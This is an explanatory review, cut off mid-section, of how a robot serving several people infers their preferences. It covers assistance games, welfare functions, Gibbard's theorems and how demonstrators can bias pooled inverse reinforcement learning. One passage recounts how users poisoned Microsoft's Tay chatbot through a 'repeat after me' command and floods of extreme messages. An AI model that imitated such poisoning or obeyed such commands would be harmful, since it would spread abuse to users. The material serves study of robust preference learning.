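# Shared control of one AI system by several people: inferring their preferences and maximising their welfare

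## One robot that serves several people

An AI system that serves several people has to learn what each of them wants and choose one course of action for the whole group. Robotics and machine learning supply methods for the first task. For the second, researchers use social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions. The two tasks interfere with each other, because people who know that a system is learning from them and will weigh their wishes against other people's may have reason to behave differently than they would alone.

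Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, might share a workshop robot that can make paperclips and staples. In the morning Ana steers it by remote control for a while, then Ben does, and the robot estimates each person's preferences from what they make. In the afternoon it works alone, and its output has to serve both. The robot will learn too little about them if they steer for only a few turns, but if they steer all day, its output at any moment will suit whoever holds the controls rather than both of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a remote-control problem of this kind. A *principal* is a person on whose behalf the AI system acts. The paper proposes letting principals take turns operating the system, so that their use of it reveals their preferences and they lose something by misleading it. The proposal builds on an older model with only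 one person.

### The assistance game with one person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model that most researchers now call the assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ, drawn at random at the start, describes what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and θ.

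The shared reward gives each player a reason to help the other. A robot that does not know θ earns more reward once it learns θ, and a human who knows θ earns more by making it easy to learn. Designers therefore do not have to program teaching and learning as separate aims. The robot also does not adopt the human's desires as its own. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should end up making coffee for that person rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

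The robot's half of the task is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that explains observed behaviour. Classic methods assume that the person acts as well as possible and as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way is not always best for the two players together. Their example with office supplies, on which Ana and Ben's workshop is based, shows why.

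In that example the human moves first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, so making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. A robot that knew θ would make 90 paperclips if θ were above 5/9, 90 staples if it were below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

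Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. Now add a robot that initially treats all values of θ as equally likely and assumes that the human works as if alone. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot can conclude only that θ is above one half. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this human. If the human makes one of each, the robot takes θ to be one half and makes the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each loses the human 0.04 in the first step but gains 3.2 in the second. Designers of systems that learn from demonstrations should therefore expect people to depart from what they would do alone. When there is one human, this departure teaches the robot and benefits both players.

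### Reading preferences from imperfect choices

People also make mistakes, and a method that treats every action as optimal would infer the wrong preferences from them. The usual remedy is a noisy-choice model, in which the probability that a person picks action a is proportional to exp(λR(a)). Here R(a) is the action's value to that person, and λ measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

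Suppose Ben makes one item per turn and his θ is 0.3, so a paperclip is worth 0.3 to him and a staple 0.7. With λ = 5, the paperclip has weight exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 and the staple exp(3.5) ≈ 33.1, so he makes a staple with probability 33.1/37.6, or about 88 per cent. That probability would be 50 per cent with λ = 0, about 60 per cent with λ = 1 and about 98 per cent with λ = 10.

The robot runs this calculation backwards. If it knows that λ is 5 and sees Ben make staples on 88 turns out of 100, it can work out that the two values differ by 0.4. It can infer the size of the gap because Ben occasionally makes paperclips. The choices of someone who never errs would show which option they prefer, but not by how much.

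However, the accuracy of the inference depends on the assumed λ. A robot that took λ to be 10 would infer a gap of 0.2 from the same hundred turns. It cannot distinguish a careful operator from one with strong preferences, because they behave alike. With one person this confusion is often harmless, because the robot still identifies the person's favourite option correctly. But when the robot has to compare Ben's gap with Ana's, an error about λ can make it misjudge whose wishes should weigh more. Unit-sum normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that they add up to one, puts everybody in the same units, but the robot still does not know λ.

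### How far the one-person game has come

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to the block-building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it learned to build little or nothing, apparently because most early guesses about where to put a block are wrong and reduce its reward. Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the person's moves and the rewards, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan.

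Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants alongside a simulated person, on houses that neither had seen in training. The simulated person working alone completed about 71 per cent of the house in 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed about 80 per cent and the person needed 158 actions. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, while the most heavily tuned PPO assistant built 7 per cent. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than without it, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

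*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that the same human and assistant play repeatedly, with a preference that may change from round to round. It gives efficient learning rules for both players that guarantee, in the long run, an average of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. The result requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins.

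*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a narrower set of games, in which a single action by the human can remove all of the robot's uncertainty. Its example is again a building task. Two blocks are in place, and the human and then the robot will each add one more. Goal A requires both new blocks at the side, while goal B requires one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants A, the robot starts with a probability of only 0.2 on A, and the human puts a block at the side. A robot that uses plain inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person with goal A would always do this and a person with goal B would do it half the time, so it raises the probability of A to one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. The human would have done no better by starting with a block on top.

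The robot can resolve the ambiguity by considering why the human chose this action when another was available. Someone who wanted B could have avoided the ambiguity by starting on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the human wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in their class of games and leaves the human no worse off. This assumes that the human picks actions with the robot's interpretation in mind and has no motive to mislead it.

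That motive is absent by definition when the robot serves a single human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver responds to it. Receivers in such games normally have interests of their own, but in the assistance game the receiver is a robot that aims to maximise the sender's utility. Ana and Ben are two senders, and the robot cannot maximise utility for both.

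### Turning several people's rewards into one number

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in 2016 that the model could be extended to groups of people with competing objectives. The robot then needs a social welfare function, a rule W(R₁, …, R_N) that turns the rewards of N people into one number to maximise. Two common choices are the sum of the rewards and their minimum.

Suppose Ana cares only about paperclips (θ = 1) and Ben's θ is 0.3, as before. In the afternoon the robot has its usual three options.

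| The robot makes | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90 | 27 | 117 | 27 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 63 | 63 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the sum makes paperclips, because switching from the mixed batch gains Ana 40 and loses Ben only 23. A robot that maximises the minimum makes the mixed batch. The objection to the sum is that Ben does badly because Ana's preferences are stronger. But a robot that maximises the minimum would reject any gain for Ana, however large, if it took a single unit from a worse-off Ben. Choosing between the rules is a moral question for the designers, which the model doesn't settle. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper under the same main title, mentions both rules and uses the sum.

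### Where full cooperation ends

Once the designers have picked a rule, the robot maximises W, but Ben maximises his own reward. He can affect his reward in the afternoon only through what the robot learned from him in the morning. Let τ_i be the demonstration that person i gives, τ₋ᵢ everybody else's demonstrations, and g the procedure that turns demonstrations into robot behaviour. The robot looks for the behaviour with the highest W(R₁, …, R_N), while person i looks for the τ_i with the highest expected value of R_i(g(τ_i, τ₋ᵢ)). These objectives coincide when N = 1 but generally differ when N = 2.

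If the robot maximises the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities and infers their preferences correctly, it makes 90 paperclips, which give Ana a utility of 90 and Ben 27. Suppose Ben instead steers as if paperclips were worthless to him. The robot infers that his θ is 0 and calculates a total utility of 90 for the paperclips and 100 for the mixed batch, so it makes the mixed batch. Ben's utility rises from 27 to 50, while Ana's falls from 90 to 50 and the true sum falls from 117 to 100.

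To bring this about when the robot assumes λ = 5, Ben needs only to make staples on 99 turns out of 100 instead of his usual 88. He prefers staples anyway, so he loses nothing by exaggerating while he is in control. The lone human also acted to influence the robot's estimate of θ earlier, when the best choice was to make one paperclip and one staple, but that made the estimate more accurate, whereas Ben's exaggeration makes it less accurate.

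Ana and Ben's disagreement creates two problems. The first is that no afternoon's work can be ideal for both of them, and a social welfare function settles what the robot should do about that. The second is that this function takes people's true rewards as input, but the disagreement gives people a reason to hide them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning from demonstrations assume the second problem doesn't arise, since they treat every demonstration as representative of what the person wants.

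### Gibbard's two theorems

A procedure that gave Ben no reason to exaggerate would need to be straightforward. A procedure is straightforward if every person, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is best for them no matter what the others do. Nobody then gains from guessing how the others will behave.

Ordinary voting lacks this property. Suppose a third colleague, Carla, joins the workshop, and the three vote on whether the robot should make clips, pins or staples. The option with the most votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Ana votes for clips and Ben for pins. Carla likes staples best, then pins, then clips. If she votes for staples, there is a three-way tie and clips win, which is her worst outcome. If she misreports her preference and votes for pins, pins win. But if Ben had voted for staples, Carla should have done so too, because a vote for pins would have produced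 the same tie and clips would have won. Her best vote therefore depends on how Ben votes. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses "manipulation" as a technical term for such misreporting, without implying wrongdoing.

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that the problem extends beyond this particular voting rule. Suppose people's actions jointly determine one definite outcome, and at least three outcomes are possible. If the procedure is straightforward for people with any preferences, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that one person can force whichever outcome they like. The problem disappears when only two outcomes are possible, since nobody gains in a majority vote by voting for the option they like less. The better-known Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case in which people submit rankings. Gibbard's own version covers any kind of input, so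 it also applies to robots. Ben's turns at the controls are a strategy in Gibbard's sense, even though he casts no ballot.

In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) considers procedures whose result is a lottery over the options. He calls a procedure unilateral if only one person can influence the outcome, and duple if the final outcome must come from a fixed pair of options. He shows that every straightforward procedure is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple ones. For example, a procedure may draw a person at random and choose their favourite option, or draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

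These lotteries give people no reason to lie about their preferences, but the results are generally poor. Suppose the workshop robot tosses a coin each afternoon to decide whether to make Ana's favourite batch or Ben's. Half the time it makes 90 paperclips and half the time 90 staples, so Ana and Ben each get 45 on average. The mixed batch would have given each of them 50, but the robot never makes it because it is neither person's favourite.

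Fickinger, Critch and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to learning from demonstrations. If a robot has finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, only finitely many demonstrations are possible. The theorem therefore applies to any procedure that turns the demonstrations of N people into robot behaviour, whether it uses inverse reinforcement learning or any other method.

The theorems show that for any acceptable procedure there are some preferences under which somebody gains by pretending, but they don't establish how common such cases are. A group whose members want much the same thing may never meet one. The theorems also require the procedure to handle every possible set of preferences, and the workshop has a narrower range. Everybody there who prefers paperclips or staples ranks the mixed batch second, a pattern that economists call single-peaked. A robot that maximises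 the minimum would make 90 paperclips if both Ana and Ben preferred them, 90 staples if both preferred those, and the mixed batch otherwise. Under that rule, neither of them can ever gain by exaggerating.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues doubt that this escape helps much in practice, because the reward functions behind real tasks can have several peaks. For example, a person may like either of two routes through a building and dislike everything in between. The researchers also do not use the standard remedy from auction theory, charging people for the effect their reports have on others, because they do not assume that the robot and its users exchange money. Both judgements seem fair for household and workplace robots, but are less obviously right for a commercial service that already bills its users.

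The theorems also assume something about what people care about. Gibbard's voters care about the final outcome and are indifferent to the act of voting. Someone who operates a robot, however, is also getting something done, so Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues state their version of the 1973 theorem for cases in which the demonstration matters little to the person giving it, compared with what the robot does afterwards. This is the case when Ana and Ben each make a handful of items in the morning and the robot makes 90 or 100 in the afternoon.

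## Learning from pooled demonstrations, and how one person can bias it

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues study how somebody would mislead a robot in practice and how much they could gain by it, which Gibbard's theorems do not show. They extend apprenticeship learning, in which a robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from a person's demonstrations, then plans its own behaviour with that reward. In *multi-principal apprenticeship learning*, each of N people has a private reward function and supplies one or more trajectories, which are records of the states they passed through and the actions they took. The robot sees all the trajectories but none of the rewards, and has to find the behaviour that maximises a social welfare function of the true rewards.

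### Separate inference and pooling

The robot can keep each person's demonstrations separate, infer a reward function for each person, combine the N functions with W, and plan for the result. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues show that if the robot remains unsure about the rewards, it should average W over the possibilities and plan for that average. The workshop robot inferred Ana's and Ben's preferences separately, but Ben could still mislead it by making fewer paperclips.

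Inferring each person's rewards separately requires highly informative data, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere and makes all behaviour equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts an older result that a robot can learn enough to imitate somebody without learning that person's reward weights. Imitation may be enough when a robot serves one person, but a robot that adds Ana's rewards to Ben's has to know how strong each preference is.

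The other approach is to pool everybody's trajectories and fit a single reward function, as if one person had produced them all. Fitting the function combines people's preferences, so the robot needs no explicit welfare function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. From GPS records of more than 100,000 miles, they estimated the drivers' "collective utility function", which measures how much a typical driver wants to avoid, say, a mile of local road or a hard left turn. For trips kept out of the training data, the routes they predicted shared about 79 per cent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The drivers presumably wanted much the same thing and had no obvious reason to distort the model.

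### Why the robot reproduces an average

The method of Ziebart and colleagues describes a trajectory τ by its feature counts φ(τ). For a taxi these include miles of motorway and the number of left turns, and for the workshop robot they could be the numbers of paperclips and staples. The reward is a weighted sum of the counts, w·φ(τ), and the robot has to estimate the weights w. It does so with a noisy-choice model that covers whole trajectories rather than single actions:

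P(τ | w) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution has the greatest entropy of all those over trajectories with the same average feature counts, so it favours some trajectories over others only as much as matching those counts requires.

Suppose each of N people gives one demonstration. The robot chooses the w that makes the whole set most probable, so it maximises the logarithm of that probability:

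Σᵢ w·φ(τᵢ) − N log Z(w)

As the weight on a feature rises, the first term grows at a rate equal to the total amount of that feature in the demonstrations. The second term grows at N times the amount that the model expects in one trajectory. At the best weights these two rates are equal, which gives

E_w[φ(τ)] = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)

The expected feature counts under the fitted model therefore equal the average of the counts that people showed.

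### Teachers who nearly agree

Averaging works reasonably well for people who differ only slightly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that everyone's weights are noisy copies of one underlying set, and they judge the robot by that set. They prove that a robot that matches the average feature counts does about as well as one that picks a teacher at random and behaves as that teacher would. When the noise is small, the random teacher's behaviour is close to the best possible, although the proven limit on the gap grows in proportion to the number of features.

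With three features and rewards that lose a tenth of their value at each step, the proof requires about 80,000 teachers to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot's total reward comes within one unit of the random teacher's, on a scale that runs up to about 17. Fewer may be enough in practice. Noothigattu and colleagues also show that in the worst case no method can beat the random teacher, even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, each of three options is the favourite of a third of the teachers. Two sets of underlying weights with different best options would produce this pattern, so the robot cannot determine which option is best.

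In easier problems, a robot can do better than copy the most common choice. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 500 teachers choosing among three options that differed on two features. One option was fairly good on both features, and each of the others was very good on one and poor on the other. The underlying weights made the balanced option best, but with enough noise most teachers preferred a lopsided one, much as Ana and Ben both have a favourite other than the mixed batch. An algorithm that allowed for the noise identified the balanced option as best in a wide range of settings, including many where it was not the most common choice.

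Teachers may also differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) presents a method that estimates each demonstrator's skill, so it can learn from a mixed group without treating everyone as an expert. Like the work on like-minded teachers, it treats bad demonstrations as honest mistakes. Such mistakes may partly cancel in a large group, but someone who exaggerates always pushes the average in the direction they prefer.

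### Shifting the average

Suppose the workshop has two rooms, and the robot learns from its users' demonstrations how much of its time to spend in the front one. Ana wants it there 70 per cent of the time and is less happy with either more or less. Ben demonstrates 20 per cent. If Ana demonstrates the 70 per cent she wants, the robot learns the average of the two, 45 per cent. To bring the average up to 70 per cent, she would have to demonstrate 120 per cent, since (120 + 20)/2 = 70. That is impossible, so she demonstrates 100 per cent, and the robot spends 60 per cent of its time in the front room.

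Fickinger, Critch and colleagues derive the general rule. If φ* stands for the feature counts that person i wants from the robot, the ideal demonstration satisfies

φ(τᵢ) = Nφ* − Σ_{j≠i} φ(τⱼ)

The required counts are N times the counts the person wants, minus the counts the others showed. If no trajectory has these counts, the person gives the closest one.

Ana's best demonstration depends on Ben's. If Ben had shown 50 per cent, she would have shown 90 and got exactly what she wanted. Ben can do the same. If he wants 20 per cent and expects her to show 100, the rule gives him a target of −60, so he shows zero. The robot then divides its time equally between the rooms, and neither person can gain by changing their demonstration. The same would happen if Ana wanted 55 per cent and Ben 45. Once both exaggerate, the robot learns only whether each person wants more or less than 50 per cent.

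A single demonstration matters less in a larger group. If nine colleagues each showed 20 per cent, Ana could raise the average only from 25 to 28 per cent by exaggerating. But pooling gives more weight to people who supply more demonstrations. If Ana gave three honest demonstrations and Ben gave only one, the average would rise from 45 to 57.5 per cent.

The example depends on Ana wanting the robot in the front room exactly 70 per cent of the time. A reward proportional to time in the front room cannot express this, because if some time there is good, more is better. If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the features and the robot reproduces the average feature counts exactly, nobody gains by exaggerating. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a learner that matches a demonstrator's feature counts earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. With N demonstrations,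 each person therefore gets the average of the rewards that the N trajectories would give them. Ana can change only her own trajectory, so she does best by demonstrating the one that is best for her.

Exaggeration can benefit a demonstrator, however, if the robot maximises the reward it infers. In the three-way vote described earlier, Ana wanted clips, Ben wanted pins, and Carla preferred staples to pins and pins to clips. If each of them demonstrates their favourite product, a robot that reproduces the average makes each product with probability one third, and Carla would only lose by demonstrating pins instead. A robot that maximises the inferred reward makes whichever product people demonstrated most often. Carla gained by misreporting her preference under this same rule in the vote, so she should demonstrate pins.

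Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call feature-matching methods "easily manipulable". That description fits when the robot maximises the inferred reward and people's preferences have a peak like Ana's, but it does not fit every robot that matches features.

### The gridworld experiment

The robot that Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues tested maximises the inferred reward. They placed it in a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features, and each demonstration lasted 40 steps. One person gave the features weights of (0.9, 1, 0), valuing the first two almost equally and not caring about the third. The researchers paired this person with two different partners and computed the person's best demonstration alongside each one.

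The person did best by demonstrating honestly when the partner valued only the first feature, but when the partner valued only the third, the computed best response differed from what the person would have done alone. This is probably because the first partner draws the robot towards something the person also likes, while the second draws it towards something the person doesn't value. The experiment shows that the best demonstration can depend on the partner, but two pairings on one small grid are too few to tell how often this happens. The incentive to demonstrate dishonestly weakens when people care enough about the results of their own demonstration.

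Some voting rules offer some protection against lying because a voter would need an impractical amount of computation to find a useful lie. Pooled demonstrations offer much less. If the robot has four moves at each of 40 steps, there are about 10²⁴ sequences of moves, far too many to check one by one. The solver instead works with the probability of being in each of the 30 cells and making each move at each step, which comes to 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 numbers. These numbers must satisfy two kinds of linear condition. The trajectory must begin in the starting cell, and the probability of being in a cell at one step must equal the total probability of moving there from the step before.

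The feature counts are also linear in these numbers, so the task is to minimise the squared distance between the demonstration's counts and the target counts under linear constraints. Standard methods solve such problems in time polynomial in the problem's size, and the moves follow directly from the solution.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues conclude that a person can compute their best response in polynomial time, whereas the earlier paper calls its solver heuristic and its answer approximate. The earlier paper's wording is better for a robot that maximises the inferred reward. The solver brings the average feature counts as close as possible to the person's target, which need not maximise what the person finally receives. Its solution may also be a random mixture of routes, which a single demonstration can only approximate. These gaps provide little protection, though, because a person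 can bias the robot without a perfect answer.

### How far Gibbard's theorem applies

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues base their general impossibility claim on Gibbard's 1978 theorem, which assumes unrestricted preferences. But rewards summed over steps cannot produce every ranking of trajectories.

Suppose the robot makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. Someone who prefers paperclips ranks two paperclips first, one of each second and two staples last. Someone who prefers staples has the opposite ranking. If a person's total reward is the sum of a fixed reward for each paperclip and each staple, they can't prefer one of each to both other outcomes.

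This restriction permits procedures that Gibbard's theorems would otherwise exclude. Suppose Ana chooses the first item and Ben the second. Each should choose the item they like better, whatever the other does, so the procedure is straightforward. Three different batches are possible, and neither person can force the result. The procedure would no longer be straightforward if Ana could like a batch with one of each item best, because her choice would then depend on Ben's.

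Such a procedure may still serve people poorly. If Ana and Ben each controlled the robot for half the afternoon, it would make 45 paperclips and 45 staples. Each of them would value that at 45, which is no better on average than the coin toss and less than the 50 each would get from the mixed batch. The procedure also relies on no step affecting later ones. On a grid, where Ana leaves the robot limits where Ben can take it, so her best moves may depend on his plans. Additive rewards rule out many rankings there too, and an impossibility result for such tasks would need its own proof.

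The objection doesn't apply to tasks with a single step. A reward function can rank M separate actions in any order, so Gibbard's theorem applies in full when M is at least three. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues describe this case as a voting system in which people receive an immediate reward from the vote they cast. For longer tasks, a misleading demonstration like the one constructed in the gridworld experiment is better evidence that people can manipulate pooled learning than the theorem is.

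### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn conversation from tweets. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had it mixing racist remarks into its posts. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch.

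Fickinger, Critch and colleagues identify three problems with Tay's design. Its users knew that they could influence it, unlike people whose ordinary conversations end up in a dataset. Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while users wanted entertainment. The users also disagreed among themselves, and the pranksters got their way by sending many extreme messages. Ana's demonstration of 100 per cent is similarly extreme, and her three demonstrations similarly outnumber Ben's one.

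The comparison is loose, because much of what Tay posted had a simpler explanation. IFLScience reported that Tay repeated whatever followed the words "repeat after me" in a message, and that it had no filter for abuse. A single user could exploit this without shifting any average. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to calling what Tay did "learning", although Tay did reuse text from its conversations with users.

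Fickinger, Critch and colleagues claim that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had read people's work accounts, where senders face consequences for offensive messages. That would probably have deterred many pranksters, but anyone willing to use the repeat command could still have done so.

### Learning rewards from people who react

A robot should not treat every unusual demonstration as an attempt to manipulate it. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies a single, well-meaning teacher whose student perceives the world's features differently. In one example, the student may match everything it can perceive in an ideal demonstration and still perform badly. The teacher can improve the student's worst possible performance by demonstrating suboptimal behaviour instead. A robot may not be able to tell such a teacher from someone like Ana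 from the demonstration alone.

Other researchers study how to learn the rewards of people who react to one another or to the learner. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In one of their examples, rangers must anticipate poachers when they plan patrols. If the rangers always patrol the same way, the poachers' choices reveal what they prefer under that patrol, but perhaps not how they would react to a different one. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games even unlimited observations under one fixed policy are not enough to choose a good new policy.

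They solve this by having the leader vary its policy to make the follower's responses as informative as possible. After K interactions, the leader's loss from choosing its policy on an imperfect estimate is of order 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in the hardest games.

The principal in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) can change the game more directly, by sending the players signals and paying them according to what they do. Earlier methods often assumed that the players had already reached an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The new algorithm works with players who are still learning, provided they do about as well in the long run as they would have with the best fixed action. Payments could also help compare Ana's preferences with Ben's, since the payment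 needed to change a person's choice measures, in money, how much the choice matters to them.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also drops the common assumption that a person's behaviour stays fixed while the robot observes it. Someone new to a task may choose badly at first, and a robot that treated those early choices as settled preferences would misjudge what the person wants.

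Changing one's behaviour while learning is different from changing it to mislead the robot. In the model of Bergerault and colleagues, the follower makes a noisy best response to each policy without considering what the leader will infer from that response. A poacher who knew that the rangers were learning from him might avoid his favourite sites for a month so that they moved their patrols elsewhere. This would make the rangers' estimate wrong, but he would lose a month of poaching at those sites.

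## Letting each person operate the robot, so that misleading it has a cost

In the learning procedure that Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues propose, anyone who misleads the robot while operating it benefits less from what it makes under their control, just as the poacher would lose out by misleading the rangers.

### The bandit apprentice game

The proposal is a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. The gambler does not know how well each machine, or arm, pays, and has to divide a limited number of pulls between finding the best arm and using it. In the *bandit apprentice game*, N people and a robot share M arms. In the workshop each product is an arm, and pulling it makes one item. Every turn has the same four steps:

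1. The robot either keeps control or hands it to one person.
2. Whoever has control picks one of the M arms.
3. Everybody earns their own reward for that arm, no matter who picked it.
4. The robot notes who picked which arm, but it does not see anybody's reward.

Each person's rewards for the M arms lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Unlike the gambler, people know their own rewards from the start. The robot tries to keep the group's average reward close to what the best arm for the group would give. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues mostly analyse a simple schedule in which each person has T turns, after which the robot takes over and acts on what it has learned.

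### When a suggestion costs nothing

The game adapts a single-person game from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), in which the person does not yet know which arm is best. In each round the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. The person then sees which arm the robot pulled and the resulting reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

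If the person already knows what they want and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot's task is easy. Chan and colleagues show that a robot that always pulls the arm the person has suggested most often has a finite expected loss, however long the game lasts, whereas in the gambler's problem the expected loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. But the same rule can fail with someone who is still learning. The person may see poor results from the best arm early on and stop suggesting it, and a robot that copies them will then never pull it again.

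A person can also play badly alone but be easy to help. Suppose someone repeats an arm if it has just given a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. They never settle on the best arm, but a robot that knows their strategy can tell from each new suggestion whether the last pull gave a reward, so it can play as well as if it saw the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. With a trained robot's help, this strategy fell 3.5 short of the total that the best arm would have given on average. The best strategy without help fell 3.2 short.

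The strategy works so well because a person loses nothing by making a suggestion that the robot can overrule. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the person and the robot take turns and the person's choice always takes effect. The strategy was much less appealing in that version, because every choice made only to inform the robot used up a real pull. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' one-person game centres on the same tension between earning reward and sending a signal. For two players who want the same thing, this tension is purely a drawback.

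When several people want different things, letting each of them operate the robot gives them a reason not to mislead it. If Ana and Ben could only suggest products, they would lose nothing by making a false suggestion. In the bandit apprentice game, the robot makes whatever they pick, so a misleading pick leaves them with an item they like less.

Having several people also makes the game harder for the robot. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that for some preferences, a robot that watches everybody and then commits to one arm keeps losing welfare at a constant rate, even if nobody makes mistakes or lies. The robot learns everybody's favourite arm, but it cannot always work out from this which arm is best for the group.

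### How many turns make lying unprofitable

Suppose the robot acts only once, after everybody has had their T turns. A person who picks an arm that isn't a favourite loses at least the gap between their best and second-best arms on that turn. The only possible gain is a better final action by the robot, which is worth at most the value of their best arm. A person who misleads the robot on enough turns will therefore lose more than they can gain.

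Ben values a staple at 0.7 and a paperclip at 0.3, so his gap is 0.4. The robot's one action can repay him at most 0.7. Two false turns would already cost him 0.8, so he will never make more than one. In general, someone whose best arm is worth R\* and whose gap is Δ cannot profit from being honest on less than a share q of their turns if

T > R\* / ((1 − q)Δ)

because they would then tell more than (1 − q)T lies at a price of at least Δ each. For Ben to be honest on at least 90 per cent of his turns, 18 turns are enough.

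Honesty here only means picking one's favourite arm. By this definition, Ben was more honest when he made staples on 99 turns out of 100, to hide his mild liking for paperclips, than when he made them on 88. The penalty for lying keeps people from misrepresenting which arm they like best, but it doesn't stop them from exaggerating how much they like it.

A few false turns can still affect the result if the robot's rule is sensitive enough to them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues therefore suggest a rule that ignores small numbers of them, which they call *plurality voting with shared control*. The robot takes the arm that each person picked most often as that person's vote, and then it pulls the arm with the most votes. To change their vote, a person has to pick some other arm at least as often as their favourite, which takes at least T/2 false turns. If C is the most that any arm can be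 worth to anybody and ε is the smallest gap, those turns cost at least εT/2, while the robot's action can repay at most C. Changing one's vote cannot pay if

T > 2C/ε

With C = 1, each person needs more than 20 turns if ε = 0.1, and more than 200 if ε = 0.01. The designers cannot infer ε from people's behaviour beforehand, so they have to assume a value. A person whose two favourites differ by less than the assumed value may still gain by lying.

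Although this rule allows more than two outcomes and gives nobody the power to dictate, Gibbard's impossibility theorem does not apply to it, because people are also affected by every item they make on the way to the final outcome.

The number of turns each person needs grows with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. If it acts K times, a person can gain up to K times as much by misleading it, so by the same reasoning each person needs more than 2CK/ε turns. For a robot that makes 90 items in an afternoon, with C and ε as before, each person would need more than 1,800 turns. The scheme therefore suits jobs in which people do most of the work themselves and the robot adds a little at the end. It also delays serving the group's interests until people have finished their turns.

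### Three people and three products

Even when these bounds are not met, rewarding people for honest turns can reduce lying. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues measure this reduction in the smallest interesting vote, which has three people, three options and one vote each. The option with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. The demonstration weight β is how much the item a person makes by voting matters to them, relative to the robot's later choice. At β = 0 this is an ordinary vote, and at β = 1 the item and the later choice matter equally.

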